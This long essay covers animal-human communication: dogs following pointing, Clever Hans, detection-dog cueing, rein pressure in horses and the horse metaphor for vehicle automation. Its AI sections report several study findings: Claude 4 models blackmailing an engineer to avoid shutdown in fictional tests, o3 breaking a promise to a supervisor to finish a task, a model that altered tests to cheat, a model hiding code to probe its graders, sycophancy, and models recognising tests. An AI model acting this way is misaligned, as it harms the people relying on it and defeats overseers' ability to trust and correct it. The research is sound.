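It is less clear that dogs understand the gesture as a message. The ManyDogs collaboration tested this at 20 sites in eight countries, and *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting data on 704 dogs. Before pointing, experimenters either made eye contact and said the dog's name, or cleared their throat and avoided eye contact. If dogs take pointing as communication, eye contact and hearing their name should help them follow it. The main analysis, of 455 dogs, found no significant difference. Dogs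 followed the point more often than chance in both conditions, but less often than researchers expected from earlier studies.

How well wolves follow human gestures compared with dogs depends a lot on whether the wolf is watching. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with the handler, and that wolf pups also bit her more. Once wolf puppies pay attention, they follow a finger held close to the container about as well as dog puppies, according to Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs’ heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?* Dogs may therefore seem better at reading people partly because they are more willing to settle down and watch them.

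### Looking at a person for help

The object-choice task tests only how animals respond to signals from people. Researchers use the unsolvable task to test whether animals also send signals to people. An animal first learns to get food out of a container. The researchers then fasten the container shut while a person stays nearby. Many dogs look back and forth between the container and the person's face. In one experiment, 73% of adult dogs and 77% of children aged 15 to 27 months did this.

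Owners naturally take this as a request for help, and many researchers agree. But an animal that has given up on the container might look at a person simply because the person is often the most interesting thing in the room. Bray's team also notes that wolves keep working at the container when dogs would turn to a person. So if dogs look at people more than wolves do, they may be asking for help or just giving up sooner.

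Riemer, Bonorand and Stolzlechner (2024), in *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, gave the task to puppies six to seven weeks old. Of the 68 that had learned to knock over a cup for food, 31 alternated their gaze at least once after the researchers fixed the cup in place. Puppies that did so more often also whimpered for longer, which the researchers take as a sign that the looks were meant for someone.

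That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The correlation was about as strong in a second test, in which the puppies faced a moving toy and had no food to ask for. An uneasy puppy might both whimper and look around, or might want comfort from a person without wanting the cup opened. The puppies also knew the experimenter, who had visited them 12 times and given them food. Earlier research had found gaze alternation in only 7 of 97 two-month-old puppies, and very few of the eight-week-old puppies in Bray's tests looked to people for help.

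A stronger design tests the animal with the person alone, with the food alone, and with both. Yoshida and Koda (2020), in *Goats’ Performance in Unsolvable Tasks Is Predicted by Their Reactivity Toward Humans*, did this with 16 goats. The goats touched the person more when a closed bucket of food was also present than when he was alone, but they did not gaze at him more. This makes touching a better candidate for a request than gazing, which might otherwise have been counted as one. However, the goats may also have pestered him because the food made them expect him to feed them.

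Yoshida and Koda also cite an experiment in which horses behaved differently towards people who knew about the food and people who didn't. That is better evidence of a request than looking alone, because a merely frustrated animal would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

### Selection or experience

Dogs might be good at following gestures because they learn from the people they live with, because people bred dogs that understood them, or because the ability was a side effect of selecting for tameness. Researchers have argued for more than 20 years about which explanation is right, and the answer matters for trainers and breeders.

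Brian Hare and colleagues argued for selection in 2002. They found that wolves raised by people were worse than dogs at using human signals to find food, while puppies a few weeks old did well even with little human contact. Bray's team later added genetic evidence by testing 375 eight-week-old puppies from a service-dog organisation that had recorded their pedigrees. The puppies did better than chance from the first trial and did not improve over the session. By comparing relatives, the team estimated that genes accounted for more than 40% of the variation in how well puppies followed pointing, and in how long they looked at a person who was talking to them.

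A figure like this, called heritability, estimates how much of the variation in skill between puppies is due to genetic differences. It does not mean that 40% of the skill comes from genes, and it does not directly measure how dogs differ from wolves. If domestication had made every puppy equally good at following a finger, there would be no variation to explain, even if genes had played a large part.

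Cimarelli and Range accept that the behaviour is heritable but doubt that it is a social skill. Heritability was below 20% when the experimenter placed a yellow block next to the correct cup instead of pointing. If puppies used the same ability to read people in both tests, heritability should have been similar in both. They suggest that the pointing test, which always came second, may have favoured puppies that could concentrate for longer. In the talking test, the person was the only interesting thing in the pen, and a moving toy might have held the puppies' attention just as well. The puppies were also already used to people, since their breeders had handled them daily from the age of five days.

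Monique Udell and colleagues argue that an animal's ability to follow human gestures depends mostly on its experience with people. In 2008 they reported that wolves used to human company could follow pointing better than pet dogs, while dogs in a shelter did poorly. On their account, an animal has to accept people as companions early in life and then learn that following their hands brings rewards. Proops and colleagues cite a comparison of wild boar and domestic pigs that offers some support, since the animals' living conditions predicted success better than whether they were domesticated.

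Results for strays are more mixed. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* found that pups followed a nearby pointing finger the most, before they could have had much experience, while juveniles mostly failed to follow it. Adults were more likely to follow a point if the previous one had led to food. Pups may start out ready to follow pointing and then learn from experience when following is worthwhile.

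Comparing animals from different homes cannot settle the question either. Liehrmann and colleagues found that older horses did better, as did horses living in groups or on pasture. But most of the horses in groups were also on pasture, so it is hard to tell whether company or space made the difference. Owners who keep horses that way may also treat them differently in other ways.

Dog breeds also differ in how well they follow pointing. *Effects of selection for cooperation and attention in dogs* (Gácsi, McGreevy and colleagues, 2009) compared 30 dogs from breeds that work in sight of people, such as herding dogs, with 30 from breeds that work out of sight and 30 mongrels. The dogs from breeds that work in sight of people followed pointing best. This suggests that selection after dogs were first domesticated has affected the skill, although people may also train and talk to herding dogs more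 than guard dogs.

### The farm foxes

Dmitri Belyaev's fox-breeding experiment, which began in Siberia in 1959, comes closest to separating the effects of selection from those of experience. The breeders selected one line of foxes for tameness and kept a second line without this selection. They never chose parents for their ability to follow gestures. In 2005 Hare and colleagues gave young foxes from both lines the object-choice task. The tame foxes did about as well as dog puppies and better than the other foxes. Selection for tameness seemed to have also improved their ability to follow gestures.

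Critics have since disputed a broader claim some biologists make from these foxes, that selection for tameness causes the "domestication syndrome", the floppy ears, patchy coats and curly tails often seen in domesticated mammals. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Belyaev's foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been selecting foxes for decades, and that some of these traits predated his experiment. They also found little evidence that the whole set of traits appears together in most domesticated species.

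The criticism weakens the gesture result less, because both lines came from farmed foxes and their shared history cannot explain why one did better. But there was only one selected line, so some of the difference could be due to chance changes in a small population. It is also unclear what the tame foxes had gained. Selection may have removed the fear that kept foxes from using an ability they already had, since a frightened fox watches for a way out instead of watching the hand. That would fit the wolves that struggled and the horses whose attention wandered.

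### Whether character training spreads in AI models

The foxes raise the possibility that training an AI model to have one disposition gives it others too, even though developers adjust a model's internal numbers rather than breeding from the best models. If so, making models safe would be much easier, because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case where good behaviour did not carry over from one setting to another. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless almost entirely through conversations without tools such as email. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers then trained copies of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved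 in fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptations like those in the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much material | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

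The advice is the closest parallel to the foxes. In those examples a person had the dilemma and the model only discussed it, but training on them improved the model's behaviour when it had a chance to misbehave itself. This training needed about a twenty-eighth as much material as the largest set of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour, while training on the test-like examples raised test scores without a matching improvement elsewhere.

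The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the advice experiment, because Lindsey is describing what often happens and the experiment shows that some training can generalize. Kutasov and colleagues' results include both outcomes.

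Findings also conflict on whether it helps to train models on documents about how AI systems behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of such documents survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored much the same on realistic tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two studies used different models and documents, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. The documents a model is trained on may also affect what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the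 same alignment training, and found that the models could end up with different values.

Giving ethical advice and refusing to blackmail someone also seem more closely related than tameness and reading gestures. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how it is scored during training. An agent that gives thoughtful advice about a colleague's expenses fraud may be less likely to commit blackmail, but that is little evidence that it will admit to skipping half the tests on a program it wrote. The person relying on it would have to check that separately, on real programming work.

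## When the partner reports what the person expects

An animal that is good at following a pointing hand may also follow movements the person makes unknowingly. If those movements depend on what the person expects, the animal's answer will tend to confirm the expectation. This unintended cueing does the most harm when people rely on the animal to tell them something they don't know, such as whether there are drugs in a car.

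### How Clever Hans got his answers

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to add, spell and name the days of the week by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to think, and Hans also answered correctly for other people when von Osten was away. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the tests he ran to find out how Hans did it.

Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. When the questioner could see the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When only the horse could see it, he was right in 8% of 49. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

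Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans was right in 50 of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the 14th tap, Hans answered 14.

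The head movement was a cue rather than a signal. In a laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was watching for. In a related experiment, even people who knew about the movements found them very hard to suppress.

Earlier controls had misled people. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that von Osten spoke only in his mind, so he tried blocking the sound, for example with ear-muffs. Hans failed 19 of the 20 tests that von Osten expected him to fail and passed all 28 that he expected him to pass. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked. Von Osten's expectations had probably produced the evidence for his theory. Von Osten also cut down one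 set of blinders so that they stuck out from the horse's head, and Hans could sometimes see around them. A newspaper then reported that Hans could answer with blinders on.

Even the horse's hesitations came from the questioner. If the questioner's head moved slightly late, Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air and drew it back, which looked as if he had caught his own mistake.

### Detection dogs and their handlers

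Police and customs officers train detection dogs to alert, with a fixed behaviour such as sitting down, when they smell a target. The handler watches the dog and reports when it has alerted. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether a handler's belief could affect the result. They recruited 18 dog-handler teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both, and had each team search four rooms twice.

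None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. The researchers chose a church because it was unlikely ever to have held either, according to their university (UC Davis, 2011). They told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target's location in two of the rooms. One of those rooms had only the paper. In the other, the paper marked where the researchers had hidden a decoy, either sausage or tennis balls, to interest the dog. A third room had unmarked decoys, and the fourth had nothing.

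Handlers called 225 alerts, all of them wrong. The average number of alerts was similar in all four rooms, but in the rooms marked with paper, handlers called alerts more often at the paper than elsewhere. The paper drew more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls did. Only 21 of the 144 searches produced no alert, according to Erowid's *False Alerts*, and these were more common in the rooms without paper.

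The paper therefore had a clearer effect on where handlers called alerts than on how many they called, possibly because handlers had been led to expect a target in every room. That expectation also means the experiment can't show how often these teams would raise a false alarm when the handler expected nothing.

The study also can't show whether the dog or the handler made the mistakes, because the observer recorded where the handler reported an alert, not what the dog did. A dog might have sat down because its handler slowed near the paper, or it might only have sniffed there and the handler took that for an alert. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011), a review of American court cases, treats these as separate faults. A trainer would have to correct the handler's movements in the first case and the handler's judgement in the second. Lit recommended repeating the study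 with video.

Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* explained that a dog's response may be subtle or ambiguous, so they have to interpret it from experience with that dog. This makes their judgement hard for anyone else to check. Ensminger and Papet recount a Nebraska case in which a dog trained to scratch at the source of a drug smell did not scratch. A trooper testified that it had alerted by sniffing more intensely, in a way that perhaps only he or someone else who knew the dog would recognise. The court decided that an alert must be something other people can observe.

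*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) reports an experiment that was closer to ordinary work and deceived no one. The researchers tested 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs find a scented oil in competitions. Each team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and told the rest nothing about the number.

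In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert. What the researchers had told the handlers made no significant difference. However, handlers later gave similar ratings of how strongly they had expected a target there, whatever they had been told, so the study could not isolate the effect of belief. The ratings may have been similar partly because many teams had missed an earlier target. Half the professional teams missed the one in the first area, and a handler who knew there were two targets might then reasonably have expected one in the last area. The professional groups were also small, with ten teams each.

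The information did affect how sport teams searched. Those that had not heard how many targets there were spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often.

DeChant and colleagues filmed the dogs but counted an alert only when the handler called one. The video was more useful for studying misses. When a handler walked past a target, the dog had usually sniffed there longer than at a similar spot nearby, by about 3 seconds for sport dogs and 9.5 seconds for professional dogs. Some handlers therefore missed a cue they could have read, while others called alerts where there was no target.

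The two results do not necessarily conflict. Lit and her colleagues gave handlers a specific place to suspect, whereas DeChant and colleagues gave them only a total, and a handler can hardly lead a dog to a spot without having one in mind.

### What a copied alert is worth

Suppose a handler believes that each of 1,000 cars contains drugs, but only 100 do. The dog goes by smell alone and alerts at 80% of the cars with drugs and 10% of those without. The probability that a car contains drugs, given an alert, is

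(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

A second dog has an equally good nose, but in half of its searches it copies the handler and alerts regardless of what it smells. It alerts at 90% of the cars with drugs (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 55% of those without (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). An alert from this dog raises the probability that a car contains drugs only from 0.10 to 0.15.

| | Dog that goes by smell | Dog that copies half the time |
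|---|---|---|
| Alerts at the 100 cars with drugs | 80 | 90 |
| Alerts at the 900 cars without drugs | 90 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 15% |
| Share of cars with no alert that contain drugs | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The numbers are invented, and neither experiment measured how often dogs copy their handlers. But the table shows why copying is easy to overlook. If a trainer hid drugs in every test car, the copying dog would look better, with 90 finds out of 100 compared with the other dog's 80. The fault shows up only in cars without drugs, which supports Ensminger and Papet's advice to include empty searches in training and testing.

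In the last row, the handler expects drugs and the dog doesn't alert. This result is as informative from the dog that copies as from one that doesn't, because the dog can't have been copying in that search and must have been going by smell. Copying therefore makes only the dog's agreement with the handler less informative.

Ensminger and Papet make a similar argument about the law. If an officer passes a hunch on to the dog, they write, the alert does not independently support the hunch. Courts have not always followed this reasoning. In one Michigan case, a handler led her dog round a test car as well as the defendant's, and it alerted only at the defendant's. The court thought that this made cueing less likely. But a defence witness pointed out that the handler knew which car was under suspicion, so a dog following her cues would also have alerted only at that car.

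### Language models that agree with the user

A language model can't see its user's head movements in a text conversation, but users often write what they expect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the user may be right. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines it as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. To measure it, researchers ask the same question with and without the stated belief, much as Pfungst compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not.

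Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions on 13 versions of small open models. They inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how the probability of each option changed. A model's gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to that of the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

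For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.20, so the gap is ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. The user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.35. The answer has not changed, but the gap has shrunk to 0.25, a push of 0.85. A model that started with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, a gap of 0.29, would have switched under the same push. Counting changed answers would make the first model look independent and the second sycophantic, even though the user influenced both equally.

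Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Presumably they learned this from ordinary writing. The other kind appeared when the user responded to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but every version further trained as an assistant abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named another option, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. The models tested are much smaller than today's best, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones.

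Reasoning before answering does not reliably stop a model from agreeing with a user's mistake. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models with users who stated false beliefs. With reasoning switched on, the models less often switched from a correct answer to an uncertain one. But when they started out uncertain, reasoning made them more likely to adopt the user's mistake. Qwen did so in 56.1% of these cases and Doubao in 39.8%.

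One could object that a sensible partner should take the user's opinion into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) partly supports this. In its experiments, models shifted towards a claim whether or not it was the user's own, and when a source described as reliable contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. On this account, sycophancy is too much of a useful tendency to update on information in the prompt, and training it away could make models worse at using that information.

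A model's answer may be more accurate if it takes the person's view into account, but doing so is still a problem for someone who wants a second opinion. Suppose a doctor thinks that a rash is an allergy and mentions this to a model, which gives her view exactly the weight it deserves. If she then treats the model's agreement as independent support, she has counted her own opinion twice, which can be harmful. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic answers made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

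### Models that follow the grader

A partner may also try to satisfy people other than its users. DeChant and colleagues found that sport dogs' false alerts came about 20 seconds later in a search than their correct ones, and suggested that a dog that has found nothing may alert to try to get its reward. AI developers also use rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

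Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

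They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, but learning that the company's leadership wanted honesty had little effect when the grader rewarded something else.

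The experiment had to give the grader preferences that conflicted with someone else's. In preliminary trials, Højmark and colleagues told models only one party's preferences, and the models inferred that others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader's preferences might therefore have been trying to please the user.

They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. The grader's preference between two harmless ways of writing the same code shifted this model's choices by an average of 86 percentage points across three opponents, compared with 33 for the original model. Cheating on tests seems to have come with a broader sensitivity to the grader's preferences.

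The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and OpenAI did not release the versions studied. But concern about graders also appears in a newer model. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about the tests that would score it.

### Whether blind testing works for AI

Pfungst solved this by keeping the answer from the questioner, and dog trainers can do the same by having someone else hide the target. In an Oregon drug case, the people who hid drugs for a certification test also wore gloves and walked to many other places, so that a dog could not find the drugs by following their trail.

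Other people in the room may also reveal the answer. In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues had 53 teams search twice, once while a judge who knew the target's location watched them and once while she faced a wall. Accuracy was statistically similar in both searches. But this judge was a researcher who knew about unintended cueing, and a judge who badly wanted the dog to succeed might have had more influence.

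Hiding an opinion from a language model is easier in one respect. Pfungst's subjects could hardly control their head movements, but a user can delete "I think it's B" before sending the message, and can start a new conversation if the opinion has already come up. The wording of a question can still reveal the opinion. "Why did the new cable cause the fault?" contains the user's theory, unlike "What could have caused the fault?" An agent with access to the user's email might find the theory there anyway.

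Withholding an opinion can also withhold useful information, as the argument about in-context updating implies. A reasonable compromise is to give the model the observations and leave out the conclusion. An engineer could report that she replaced the cable on Monday and that the failures began on Tuesday, without adding that she blames the cable. The model may still reach the same theory, but it will do so from the evidence.

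Once the model has answered, she can ask for the best case against her own view. If she only objects and the model changes its answer, she learns very little, because Yao and colleagues' models gave up correct answers under the same kind of pressure. She learns more if it keeps its answer, just as a handler who expects drugs learns more when the dog doesn't alert.

Someone who uses an agent to find bugs can also run the equivalent of empty searches by including some programs that are known to work and counting how often the agent reports a fault in them. A test that used only faulty programs would reward an agent that always reported a fault.

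None of this removes the expectations about its grader that a model brings from training. Testers would have to hide from the model what they are testing, which is much harder than hiding a user's opinion. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between grader and user directly in the prompt, some models recognised the test. One sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this. The researchers used invented documents partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure the method will keep working, since more capable models may notice that someone has changed their beliefs. Hans got the answer wrong when he could not see the questioner, but a model that recognises a test may pass it for that reason, and its score would then be poor evidence of what it does at work.

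## Steering a partner that has its own judgement

A rider who wants to slow down has to let the horse know, mostly by touch, using the reins, their legs and their weight in the saddle. The horse still places its own feet and watches for danger, so the two steer together. Unlike the rider, a user who wants a second opinion from an AI can keep their own view to themselves.

### Pressure and release

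Reins connect the rider's hands to a bit, usually a metal bar that lies across the horse's tongue. An untrained horse has no idea that a pull on the bit means "slow down". It wants the pressure to stop and will try different things until it does. Trainers use this to teach a signal in four steps:

1. The rider puts a light pressure on the reins.
2. If the horse does not respond, the rider gradually increases the pressure.
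3. The horse tries something. If it raises its head or opens its mouth, the pressure stays.
4. When the horse slows down, the rider releases the pressure immediately.

Releasing the pressure teaches the horse which response was right. McLean and Christensen (2017) explain in *The application of learning theory in horse training* that if light pressure always comes before stronger pressure, the horse learns to respond before the pressure builds.

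*Straight from the horse's mouth* (Eisersiö, 2023) measured rein tension and response time in 20 horses as they learned to step backwards for a handler standing beside them. Over the first eight attempts with a bridle, the median peak tension, adding both reins together, fell from 35 newtons to 17, and the median response time fell from 6 seconds to 2.6. (Ten newtons is about the weight of one kilogram.) In 18% of all attempts, the horse stepped back while the handler was still picking up the reins. Picking up the reins had become a cue without the handler intending it, much as a questioner's head movement had for Clever Hans.

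Suppose a rider asks a trotting horse to walk by pulling on the reins. The horse walks, but she keeps pulling for another second. It throws up its head, and then she lets go. Because raising its head seemed to bring relief when walking hadn't, after a few repetitions the horse may throw up its head whenever she takes up the reins. If she never lets go, it may stop responding to the bit. Riders then call it "hard-mouthed" and tend to pull harder.

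A horse can also get some relief on its own by opening its mouth. In the same experiment on stepping backwards, the median rein tension dropped from 19 newtons to 11 while a horse had its mouth open. This relief can reward the horse for gaping even when the handler's timing is good.

Releasing as early as possible isn't always best, though. Eisersiö recounts an experiment in which riders brought young horses from trot to walk in two ways. In one, they released the reins as soon as the horse slowed, and repeated the signal until it walked. In the other, they held on until the horse walked. The horses took longer to walk with the first method, but gaped and pushed against the bit less. In another experiment, foals learned to follow a lead rope quickly if the trainer released it after one step, but responded correctly more often in the long run if the trainer waited for four steps. The rider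 has to decide what counts as the response, and release when the horse gives it.

### What riders do with the reins

Riding makes this harder because the horse's head and the rider's hands both move. Eisersiö also had nine riders take eight horses from trot to walk, and analysed 568 of these transitions. The table gives her estimates of the combined tension on both reins, in newtons, for a horse that held its face vertical and did nothing except slow down.

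| Stage | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting, before the signal | 46 | 15 | 102 |
| Rein signal | 61 | 21 | 115 |
| Changing from trot to walk | 44 | 19 | 80 |
| Release | 37 | 17 | 69 |
| Walking | 26 | 3 | 78 |

The signal raised median rein tension by only 15 newtons, while the tension was already varying by 87 newtons as the horse trotted, so the horse has to distinguish the signal from that variation. The release was also slight, since the riders still had 37 newtons on the reins, while the handler in the stable had let them go slack.

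Riders released the reins during the change to walk in 70% of transitions, before it in 19% and after it in 11%. Over eight attempts, the horses did not respond any faster, and peak rein tension fell by about 10%, compared with about half in the stable. Poor timing may partly explain the weaker improvement, but these horses also already knew the signal and had less to learn. Eisersiö also suggests that some riders deliberately delayed the release to avoid rewarding a horse for leaning on the bit.

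Riders often misjudge how hard they are pulling on the reins. According to EquiMed's *Research* (2013), researchers at Duchy College in Cornwall asked 261 people at two equestrian events to hold the reins of a life-sized model head as if riding a walking horse. Participants rated their own tension from 0 to 8, while an observer read the actual tension from lights that the participants couldn't see. Most participants overestimated their tension. Show jumpers were the least accurate and dressage riders the most, and professionals were more accurate than amateurs.

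This was a pilot study, and a model head does not pull back. Some of the gap may also come from the scale, since a rider's idea of "maximum" may not match the top of the measured scale. Even so, the gap suggests that coaches can't assume riders understand "a bit less rein" as they do. Riders also differ from one another. In *Riders' application of rein tension for walk-to-halt transitions on a model horse* (2014), the tension that 12 riders put on the left rein to ask for a halt ranged from about 3 to more than 28 newtons.

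Riders overestimate their own rein tension, but they may still use too much. Piccolo and Kienapfel (2019), in *Voluntary Rein Tension in Horses When Moving Unridden in a Dressage Frame*, measured rein tension in 13 horses moving in fixed reins without a rider, then in the same horses under their usual riders. The horses chose a contact of around 1 kg, while the riders used around 3 kg, according to Horse & Hound's *Riders use more rein tension than horses would choose, study shows*.

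### "Stop" and "go" at the same time

A horse learns to speed up when the rider's legs press its sides, and to slow down when the reins tighten. If the rider does both at once, speeding up or slowing down may relieve only one of the two pressures, so the horse has no correct response. It may do nothing, or try something else, such as bucking or rearing. If the rider drops the reins when the horse rears, it has found that rearing brings relief.

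*The Contribution of Equitation Science to Minimising Horse-Related Risks to Humans* (Starling, McLean and McGreevy, 2016) recommends giving one signal at a time and using each signal for only one response. Dressage riders often break the second rule by using the reins to slow the horse, turn it and arch its neck. Starling and colleagues acknowledge that their principles have rarely been tested separately, but the advice follows fairly directly from how horses learn from the release of pressure.

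The International Society for Equitation Science used to define conflict behaviour as the result of such opposing signals. Dyson (2025), in *Promoting Harmonious Horsemanship*, considers this too simple and describes a new definition she and her colleagues have proposed, "responses reflective of competing motivations". These motivations may come from contradictory signals, but also from fear, confusion or pain. One horse carried its head tilted to the side, which a judge might have put down to avoiding the bit. The tilt disappeared when nerve blocks numbed the hind-leg pain that was making the horse lame.

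The newer definition is more useful to a rider because it doesn't assume what causes the behaviour. But it also makes the behaviour harder to interpret, since a gaping mouth might mean bad timing, a badly fitting bit or a sore back. Removing one possible cause, as the nerve block did, and seeing whether the behaviour stops gives much better evidence of the cause than the behaviour alone.

### The horse as a model for automated vehicles

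By the early 2000s, airliners could fly themselves for long stretches, but their pilots often had trouble telling what the automation was doing. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, proposed that designers take the horse as a model. In its example, a cyclist crossing a crowded park has to stop every time she needs to read her map. A mounted policeman can cross the same park while attending to other things, because his horse avoids the trees and people and he can feel what it is doing.

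The policeman can also change how much he lets the horse decide. On a tight rein, he directs its movements closely. On a loose rein, he lets it choose its path, as a cowboy does while roping cattle, but he still feels its movements and can correct them. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that tight and loose rein may be two ends of a continuum. A driver might move along it by gripping a joystick more firmly.

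The joystick would carry the driver's input to the automation and the automation's input to the driver at the same time. If the automation was steering left, the stick would push left, and the driver could follow or push back without switching anything off. In some airliners, by contrast, the pilot's stick is sprung and gives feedback only about the pilot's own movements.

Real reins carry signals less reliably than this suggests, because their tension varies so much with the stride and riders judge it so badly. A joystick can measure the driver's force exactly and need not jolt with every step. Flemisch and colleagues also point out that horses need training and constant vigilance, and say they are not proposing a temperamental vehicle.

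Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, tested the idea with ten people, who used a joystick to drive along a winding road in a simulator at four levels of automation: manual, tight rein, loose rein and fully automatic. On a loose rein, the automation did most of the driving, but the driver still had to push the stick a little in bends and to accelerate. As they drove, participants searched for items on a second screen, completing an average of 6.6 of these tasks when driving manually and 35.2 when the car drove itself.

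At the end of the experiment, the automation failed in a bend. All five drivers in the fully automatic condition left the road, while all five on a loose rein stayed on it, although some strayed into the opposite lane. If the condition had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 252 chance that the five who left the road were exactly the five in full automation. The result is striking for such a small experiment, but drivers in full automation could take their hands off the stick, so having a hand on it may have mattered more than feeling what the automation was about to do.

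### Sharing control or taking turns

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time, as a rider and horse do on a loose rein. In traded control, they take turns, and the one not in control watches or does something else. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a debate about which is better for cars. Abbink argues for sharing, de Winter argues for trading, and Petermeijer tries to settle the debate.

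Abbink starts from the fact that most automated cars still need a person to take over when something goes wrong. Someone who has only been watching may have lost track of the traffic, forgotten what mode the car is in, or lost skill through lack of practice. A driver who feels the wheel move can notice the automation's limits before it fails. He cites the joystick experiment as evidence, although he calls the failure "silent" when the original report mentions a warning sound. If anything, the sound makes the result worse for full automation, because drivers using it left the road despite a warning.

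De Winter replies that riding a horse is difficult and dangerous, and that sharing the steering brings little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113 km/h instead of 106. If the car starts to change lanes when the driver doesn't want to, they turn the wheel against each other.

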